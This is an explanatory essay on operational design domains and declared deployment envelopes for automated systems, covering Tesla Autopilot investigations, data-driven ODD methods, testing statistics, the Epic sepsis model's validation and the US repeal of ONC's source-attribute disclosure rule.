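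NHTSA had closed its own inquiry that January without finding a defect. Carmakers did not design the automatic brakes of the time for crossing traffic, so NHTSA reasoned that failing to brake for the truck was not a malfunction. The NTSB was concerned that a system with this limitation could run on a road with crossing traffic. The two findings are compatible, just as an accuracy figure can be correct for the test and irrelevant to a particular user.

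After the crash, Tesla changed the software so that the timing of warnings to hold the wheel depended partly on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot was traveling at 69 mph when it hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car's driver died. The contributing causes listed in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* include Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits. In October 2021, NTSB's chair complained that Tesla had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

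NHTSA had by then opened a new investigation and reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, 13 of them fatal. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them, it was five seconds or more. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that let drivers use it so widely.

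Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy, as Teslarati quotes it, covers the use of Autosteer (Autopilot's steering function) outside controlled-access highways, and eventually suspends drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. It makes supervision stricter outside the intended conditions but still allows Autosteer to be used there. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

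Installing an update does not show that it works. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. A limit that a driver can turn off is closer to a warning in a manual than to an enforced ODD.

Detection can fail too. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, another Tesla system that needs a watchful driver. The agency was concerned that FSD did not detect when glare or airborne particles had degraded its cameras, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla judged that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The company had begun dropping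 radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021. Glare that blinds the cameras can also disable a monitor that relies on them, so there is a good argument for checking visibility with a different kind of sensor.

NHTSA escalated the FSD inquiry in March 2026 and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, to illustrate the system's "operating envelope". It also asked how long the system takes at each stage, from an obstruction coming into view to recognition, alert and disengagement. A deployment envelope for FSD would contain much the same figures.

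Driverless services also have trouble inside their boundaries. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software fix had stopped 2,895 Waymo vehicles from breaking the rules around school buses. CBT News reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix. Confining a car to approved streets does not help if the car mishandles something common on those streets.

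### The rules in force in 2026

US federal law leaves most of this to manufacturers. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that there are no federal performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring, and no federal risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Companies may send NHTSA safety self-assessments, but the agency does not evaluate them, and many contain little technical information. NHTSA therefore tends to act after crashes, through defect investigations and recalls.

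Manufacturers also certify their own vehicles against the general federal safety standards. Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of the process and data behind that certification, including any decisions that particular standards did not apply.

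Some state and international rules come closer to what the NTSB wanted. California requires a company seeking to deploy driverless cars to identify the cars' ODD and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in places including Europe and Japan, allows drivers to activate a Level 3 lane-keeping system only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The car must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and signal the driver to take over.

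### Why a crash rate stays inside its ODD

A crash rate depends on the mix of roads, just as accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. If a system has one crash per million miles on motorways and five on city streets, a driver who does 95% of their miles on motorways would average 1.2 crashes per million miles, and one who does 30% would average 3.8. If the ODD includes only motorways, the developer has no city crash rate with which to calculate these averages.

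Comparisons with human drivers go wrong in the same way. If people crash four times per million miles overall but 1.5 times on motorways, a motorway system with two crashes per million miles is less safe than people on the roads where it operates. It looks twice as safe only because it is compared with the overall human rate.

A crash rate also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla usually publishes its rates as miles per deployment of an airbag or similar device, and it receives crash data from its cars mostly when one deploys. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 included an airbag deployment. Handover matters too, because a system that switched off a second before every impact would have a perfect record if the count included only crashes that happened while it was on. In the FSD inquiry, NHTSA counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds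 before it.

### From flight envelopes to trained models

Aircraft designers have long specified a flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft must work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues extended this to trained models in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). They start with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and assign part of these to each subsystem, so that a model has its own operational design domain (ODD). They describe each ODD by the environment, the aircraft's operation (speed, altitude, angles) and the health of the system, for example whether the model must cope with a failed sensor.

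Their example is a component for take-off. Its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound, and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Too little data exists on take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. An airport at −500 feet is then outside the model's ODD but inside the component's, and the component must recognise this case and handle it by some other means. Stating the two boundaries separately shows where the model's measured performance applies and where another part of the system has to take over.

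Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data that a model may receive. *Nominal* data lie in the interior of the ODD, *edge cases* have exactly one parameter at its limit, *feasible corner cases* lie at the vertices, and *outliers* fall outside. Two further categories are harder for a monitor to detect. An *inlier* is an erroneous value that looks normal, such as an altitude in metres that the software interprets as feet. A *novelty* is within the limits of every stated parameter but would have been outside the ODD if the designers had included another relevant parameter. Designers can miss, for example, that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. The component could detect that case because the speed would be above its limit, but it could not detect a problem with a missing parameter that nobody measured.

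Ordinary classifiers can also enforce only the limits they can check. A text detector could reject anything under 100 tokens, because it can count them. It cannot reliably detect whether the writer is a schoolchild or is using a second language, so the developer would have to declare those limits and rely on the deployer to observe them. It is even more doubtful that a language model offered for any task has a boundary to check.

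### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. They can often give sensible ranges for single parameters but find it much harder to predict how the parameters depend on one another, especially for something as complex as weather. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate the ODD's boundary from recorded operating conditions.

In their method each recorded point has a bell-shaped zone of influence around it. For any new set of conditions x, the affinity to recorded point i is a number αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The overall affinity is

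α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two recorded points give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give none, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the new conditions count as inside the ODD, although neither point would have been enough alone. The researchers set the threshold using held-out data, to limit how often it wrongly excludes valid conditions. They also supply examples known to be outside the ODD. If one of these scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the zone that contributes most to its score and repeats this until the example is safely excluded.

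The zones of influence can exclude combinations of conditions that nobody recorded. A simpler method, which stretches a surface around all the recorded points, could include such combinations if the records contained only warm, dry days and cold, wet ones. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on an aviation case.

The calculated boundary shows where valid data exist, not where a model is accurate, so a developer would still have to test inside it. The boundary also does not reflect how often conditions occur. The researchers merge near-duplicate records and keep a count of the visits, but they do not use the count to set the boundary.

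### Too many combinations, and no frequencies

A modest operational design domain can contain more cases than anyone could test. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, trying each once would take about two years, and a single success would show very little about a combination's failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, so doing that for every combination would take more than three billion tests.

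Engineers can reduce the work in several ways. They can skip combinations that cannot occur, such as snow in a heatwave. They can also remove one value from each attribute, which cuts the total to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 but means the service runs in fewer conditions. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. With no values removed, there are 720 pairs, and one test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This is a good way to find faults that two conditions produce together.

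Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that tests are a poor way to produce an accuracy figure when they do not reflect how often each condition occurs. An operational design domain (ODD) that only lists conditions also leaves out this information. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so it scores 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% with the numbers reversed. Both tests are inside an ODD of "photographs of cats and dogs", so two deployers who respect the limits can see accuracy differ by the same eight percentage points.

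Safety targets also depend on how often inputs occur. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats the frequency of inputs as a key requirement when defining an ODD. One of Pai's examples is a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. The safety analysis allows four misses in 10,000 flights, or two misses in 10,000 signs, because an average flight encounters two signs. By the same arithmetic, a model used on a route with four signs per flight could miss only one sign in 10,000.

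Wiesbrock's remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD. A modeller specifies how common each condition is, such as rain or winter, and writes functions that describe how conditions are linked, such as how temperature varies with season. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination occurs. The functions replace the usual tables of conditional probabilities, which become unmanageable in a large model. Testers can draw random test cases from these frequencies, calculate how many they need, and reweight old test results when the expected frequencies change. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach with a model of an automatic train's surroundings.

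Random sampling also avoids much of the coverage problem. About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the one-in-1,000 claim as an average over the whole ODD, whether there are a hundred combinations or a million. But the guarantee covers only the average. Those tests would cover fewer than 0.3% of the million combinations, and one that occurs once in 100,000 journeys would have about a 3% chance of appearing. If that combination involves a child behind a school bus, testers need to look for it deliberately, then exclude the extra cases from the average or give them less weight.

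A developer could also publish a minimum instead of an average. The cat-and-dog classifier is at least 85% accurate for any mixture of cats and dogs, so a deployer that does not know its mixture can still rely on that figure. But the developer can promise a minimum only for groups it has tested well enough to measure separately, and only if accuracy does not vary much within each group.

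## The case for testing at the place of use

A car can check its position against a map, but a hospital has no sensor to detect that its doctors work differently from those at the hospitals where a developer tested a model. Many clinical AI researchers conclude that a model's accuracy depends on where it is used, and that no statement from the developer can replace local validation.

### Why a model can fail at the next hospital

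*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical specialist hospital that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious infection on the ward. The model works well there, so a rural partner hospital adopts it, but it performs badly in the new setting. Only the first hospital had a programme to control antibiotic use. The developers could easily have left the programme out of a deployment envelope, because it applied to every patient in their data.

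Models learn from what doctors do as well as from patients' bodies. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts deaths is partly predicting those decisions, and hospitals make them differently. A developer could remove information about doctors' decisions to make the model work more widely, but that information is often highly predictive. Futoma and colleagues think the demand for universal models often produces ones that are mediocre everywhere. They accept that some image-reading models may work across many countries, and that the infection model might suit a neighbouring hospital with very similar practices. The neighbouring hospital would need a description of the first hospital to judge that similarity.

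Researchers often treat external validation, a test at one or a few other hospitals, as the final check on a model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues object, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), that researchers often choose test data because it is available, not because it resembles data from the hospitals that will use the model. They propose that each hospital test the model before deployment and again at intervals, since patients and practices change. The hospital would first test the model on past records, then run it in *silent mode*, recording its predictions for current patients and comparing them with actual outcomes. It could then use the results to tune the model.

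Staff do not see the model's predictions during a silent test, so the test cannot show how they would respond. A hospital that wants to know whether patients benefit must also study the model while staff are using it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

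Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a popular sepsis prediction tool in 2021. They examined the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

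The team also counted alerts at a score of 6 or more. The following table is derived from the totals, which are also summarised by NHLBI, a US government research institute.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught. Its overall accuracy was 80%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

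Epic disputed the findings, telling Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic also said a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. By insisting on validation before deployment, Epic conceded that its own figures were not enough for a hospital to rely on.

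A later study at the same Michigan health system suggests that accuracy depends on more than where a model is used. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, for 77,000 adults, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from every stage of the stay. The researchers warned that some of the information reaches the model too late to be of much use to clinicians. The two studies covered different patients, so timing may not explain the whole gap between 63% and 87%. But a local figure also needs a statement of the conditions under which it was measured.

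### Would an envelope have warned the hospital?

The Michigan hospital was arguably well within the model's intended use, since it was treating adult inpatients in the US. An envelope that listed only the population, inputs and users would probably have reassured its staff.

The definition of the task would have been more informative. Epic counted as sepsis the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals differ in how they bill and that clinicians miss cases. He also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. If Epic had stated its definition beside the AUC, a careful buyer could have seen that the figure measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised. A hospital that wanted to catch the cases its clinicians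 missed would then have had reason to run its own test.

The buyer still could not have predicted an AUC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external validations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that researchers who compared hospitals found the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Epic could have listed these as limits only if it had already made a similar comparison. An envelope would therefore have given Michigan a good reason to test the model but could not have replaced the test.

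### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

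Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local data. For comparison, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
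| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figure was a reasonable guide, though a little low for two of the systems. But it did not help in setting the threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's 14. Some of the variation may come from tuning, which gave each system a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues had no results for an untuned version, so they could not measure how much tuning helped.

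The researchers also tested a model that was already in use. Its alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Because the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, the model could have helped make its own predictions look right. Silent testing avoids this problem, but the four systems relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. Under one definition, when they counted only sepsis within eight hours of a prediction, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care. A single figure for a whole hospital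 can therefore be misleading for an individual ward, as a developer's figure can be for a hospital.

### How many patients a local test needs

Only patients who have the condition count towards a model's sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 384 cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital must study about 384 ÷ 0.02 = 19,200 patients to find that many. A wider margin or a more common condition makes the test much smaller.

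| Margin of error | Cases | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 384 | 19,200 | 5,490 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 6,900 | 1,970 |
| ±8 points | 54 | 2,700 | 770 |

Small hospitals may need a long time to collect enough cases. Dutta and colleagues' data included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest of the three definitions. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to collect 384 cases, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. They could not repeat a test of this precision every year.

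Somebody also has to decide which patients had the condition. Reviewing 19,200 records at ten minutes each would take 3,200 hours. Dutta and colleagues instead wrote database queries to identify sepsis and checked 35 records by hand. This takes far less time, but it requires staff who can write the queries, and the result depends on the definition of sepsis they choose. For other conditions there may be no shortcut. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that needs biopsies to find out whether a model has read its scans correctly.

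### Labelling fewer patients

A hospital can save work by choosing which records to label. Let H be 1 when the model is right about a patient and 0 when it is wrong, and let Z be a group to which the patient belongs, such as those with low scores. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

The first term is the variation within groups and the second is the variation between them. If the hospital samples every group in proportion to its size, the second term no longer adds to the error. It can reduce the error further by labelling a larger share of cases in the groups where the outcome is least certain, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

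Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patients, 400 of them with sepsis, and a model that detects 90% of cases. The hospital groups the patients by the model's score and labels 7,000 records.

| Score | Patients | Records labelled | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (alert) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 360 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 15,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 10 |

The estimated sensitivity is 360 ÷ 400 = 90%, with a margin of error of about four points. Labelling 7,000 records at random would give a margin of five points, and the hospital would need to label about 10,000 to reduce it to four. But each case found in the low group counts as five, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate by about a point.

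This works less well if the model is poor. Li and colleagues grouped inputs by a neural network's confidence in its answers, and found that this reduced the number of labels needed by much less when the network fit the new data badly, which is when a deployer most needs the test. They had more success with the network's last internal layer, whose activity reflects how the network represents each input. They chose a small sample whose pattern of activity resembled that of the whole collection, and needed only about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Their experiments measured overall accuracy, though, and Epic's new model is built from decision trees and has no such layer, so a hospital could not simply copy the method to measure the model's sensitivity to sepsis.

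### Which hospitals test

In a 2024 survey published by ONC, the federal health IT office, 82% of US hospitals that use predictive AI said they had checked the accuracy of at least some models on their own hospital's or health system's data. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked. The share that had checked all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

These figures probably overstate how much careful testing takes place. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the survey didn't cover how many patients each test included or how the hospital defined the outcome. A hospital that checked 50 records could give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial on 200,000 encounters.

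Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 76% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, 41% had, down from 44% a year earlier. Paige Nong, who led a University of Minnesota study of the 2023 survey, said that many better-funded hospitals can design and evaluate their own models, while poorer ones buy them "off the shelf". The hospitals least able to test a model are therefore more likely to depend on one built for other hospitals' patients.

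*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, for tasks such as writing up consultations. Critical access hospitals were less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. Small hospitals are therefore adopting generative tools, whose output is harder to score than a sepsis alert.

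Joining a larger system helps a hospital because it can use a model that the whole system has trained and tested, as Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals could. An independent hospital could pool data with others, but it would then rely partly on results from elsewhere.

### What a declaration adds to a local test

Small deployers complain, fairly, that they cannot afford full local validation. A declared envelope would make the tests they can afford more useful, because a hospital needs fewer cases to check a stated figure than to estimate accuracy precisely without one.

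Suppose a developer claims 90% sensitivity at a stated threshold, for a stated definition of sepsis, and a hospital tests the model on 50 cases. If the claim holds there, the model has about a 2.5% chance of catching 40 or fewer, so that result would be a good reason to doubt the claim. A model that caught only a third of cases, as the first Epic model did at Michigan, would almost certainly fail this test. A model with 80% sensitivity would fail only a little over half the time. At 2% prevalence, the hospital would need about 2,500 patients to get 50 cases, which is manageable for many small hospitals.

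The envelope also helps a hospital decide what to test first. The hospital would begin with the definition of the condition, since it can apply its own definition to records it already has. It would then check how many alerts the recommended threshold produces, which requires no labels. If it treated many more cancer patients than the developer's test sites, it could spend its labelling budget on those patients. Without a declaration, it would have to guess which differences mattered. Michael Craige, the founder of an AI company, made a similar point in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. He opposed the repeal of US model-card rules, arguing that it would leave each buyer to devise its own checks.

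How testing is divided between the developer and the institution using the model can depend on how widely the developer offers it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching validation to the intended scope of deployment. For a model meant for one institution, local tests followed by a silent trial may be enough to show that it performs well there. Tests across institutions matter more when the model is meant for wider use, and the developer is usually better placed to arrange them.

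Epic's new sepsis model is already an example of a declared limit and local testing working together. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Only the hospitals could find out how much this limit mattered to them. When Wong and colleagues applied it, they had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

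## The case against a disclosure requirement

Opponents of compulsory disclosure think hospitals usually gain nothing from a declared envelope, because developers spend money on documents that buyers and clinicians ignore. They also object that a developer can point to the declared limits when its model fails. Since January 2025, the United States has required developers of certified hospital software to supply something close to a deployment envelope with their predictive tools, but this requirement will end on 28 December 2026.

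### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health-record software. Participation is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% had it in 2021. In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised the criteria for software that supports clinical decisions. *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the rule defined predictive tools broadly, as any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, whatever the risk to patients. Both a sepsis alert and a model that predicts missed appointments would count.

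Developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), lists the main ones: the tool's developer, funder, purpose, target patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. The software had to give users a plain-language version, on screen or through a link, and let them record and change attributes.

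### Why ONC removed them

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement, which was less than a year old. ONC (2025) wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the attributes had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

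ONC gave several other reasons. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had once forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but saw no sign of them. The rule also applied only to certified software, so a company selling a similar tool separately did not have to disclose anything. Developers also said the work was holding back innovation.

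The repeal also had a political reason. HTI-1 had cited two executive orders that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a new order required agencies to review what they had done under one of them. ONC pointed out that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before that revoked order was issued. Even so, the requirement would probably have come up for review regardless of how many people read the attributes, so its repeal can't be attributed to the evidence alone.

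ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It removes the source attributes and the duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

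According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters argued that the model cards were meant for hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but kept its plan to remove the attributes. It said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

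ONC was more receptive to comments on the 13 privacy and security criteria, which it had also proposed to remove but kept after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that providers feared having to verify those features themselves, and that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least bargaining power over contracts. Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers cannot easily check security, whereas the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But buyers cannot easily check what data a vendor used to train or test a model either, so the argument for keeping the privacy and security criteria seems to apply about equally well to the source attributes.

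### Who was meant to read them

Clinicians' reading habits are a poor measure of whether the attributes were useful. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide what to do about one patient, and the tool's validation data will rarely help. A committee deciding whether to buy the tool needs that data, but only has to read it once. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinicians and a committee of eight, and only the committee reads the attributes. Fewer than 1% of potential readers have opened them, but the attributes have still informed a decision that affects every patient the tool scores.

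The California Department of Justice (2026) made a similar case in a letter opposing the proposal. The department had been asking hospitals about their decision-making tools since August 2022. Many said that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was hidden behind "proprietary walls". Their answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that they used the attributes, since the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply them.

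The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected over 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated AI transparency as important. The respondents had joined an organisation that promotes responsible health AI, and some worked for technology firms or universities rather than hospitals. Calling transparency important in a survey also committed them to nothing. Hospitals' actions are more informative, and the California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have used the coalition's model card.

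Opponents of a mandate could argue that if Kaiser Permanente can get a model card without a law, perhaps every hospital that wants one can. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to get one by writing the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements. This should work for a large hospital system with lawyers and a big budget, but a small independent hospital has much less leverage over its software vendor and is also less likely to test models itself.

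ONC said that clinicians struggle with model cards, and California replied that the cards should be improved. That is reasonable, but it is also a concession that the cards might not have been working. In a footnote to its letter, California also accepted that transparency has limits in an industry with so many different actors.

### How much the missing evidence proves

An absence of evidence counts for something only if evidence would probably have appeared. Let p be the probability, before looking, that hospitals were making real use of the attributes, and q the chance that somebody would have published proof of it by now if they were. When nothing has appeared, the probability of use falls to

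p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

If the prior probability of use (p) is 50%, and the chance that use would be reported (q) is 80% because someone is counting and publishing, then silence lowers the probability of use to about 17%. If q is 10%, silence lowers it only to 47%.

In the first year q was probably low. Researchers need time to collect data and publish, and the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model appeared three years after the model's release. If a committee read a vendor's document at a meeting, no click would have been recorded. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the attributes, but nobody had published usage data.

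ONC cited usage figures for another criterion but offered none for the source attributes. To show that clinicians were using software that reconciles medication lists, it pointed to developers' test reports for 2024, in which Epic alone counted 66 million reconciled medications. Those reports covered the year before the source attributes became compulsory. ONC's source for the statement that clinicians lacked time was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, written less than four months after the requirement began. The developers it represents may well have been right, since they see how people use their software, but they pay for compliance and so had an interest in the answer.

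Supporters had no better evidence. California's letter named no hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of a source attribute. By the time ONC issued the final rule, the requirement had been in force for almost 22 months, long enough for a hospital that had avoided a bad purchase to say so. The lack of such reports proves little, because hospitals seldom publicise the products they turn down, but supporters were asking ONC to keep a federal mandate and needed at least a few examples.

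The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether disclosure works. It does give some reason to doubt that clinicians will read 31 items during care, as even some of the requirement's defenders accepted. The question about committees is still open, though a click count from the largest vendors, or a question in the annual hospital survey that ONC publishes, might have largely answered it.

### What disclosure costs

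The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this total is based on savings of $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, so the total is the present value of savings over all future years.

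The total covers 21 criteria, many of which have nothing to do with AI, so it does not show what the source attributes cost. We can't infer their share from the number of criteria either, because the proposal would have removed 34 criteria instead of 14, yet eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* put its savings at $1.53 billion, almost the same as the total.

ONC once forecast that the attributes would bring $3 billion in benefits for sepsis. Even 40% of that would have exceeded HTI-5's total savings, which come to about $1.1 billion over ten years before discounting. But the forecast assumed that hospitals would read the attributes and switch to more sensitive models. It may also have been too high from the start, because Epic had released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, before the attributes existed.

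Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. If documenting a tool and keeping the documents current costs $200,000, a company with 500 hospital customers spends $400 per customer, while a start-up with five spends $40,000. The start-up might drop the product, leaving hospitals with fewer tools to choose from.

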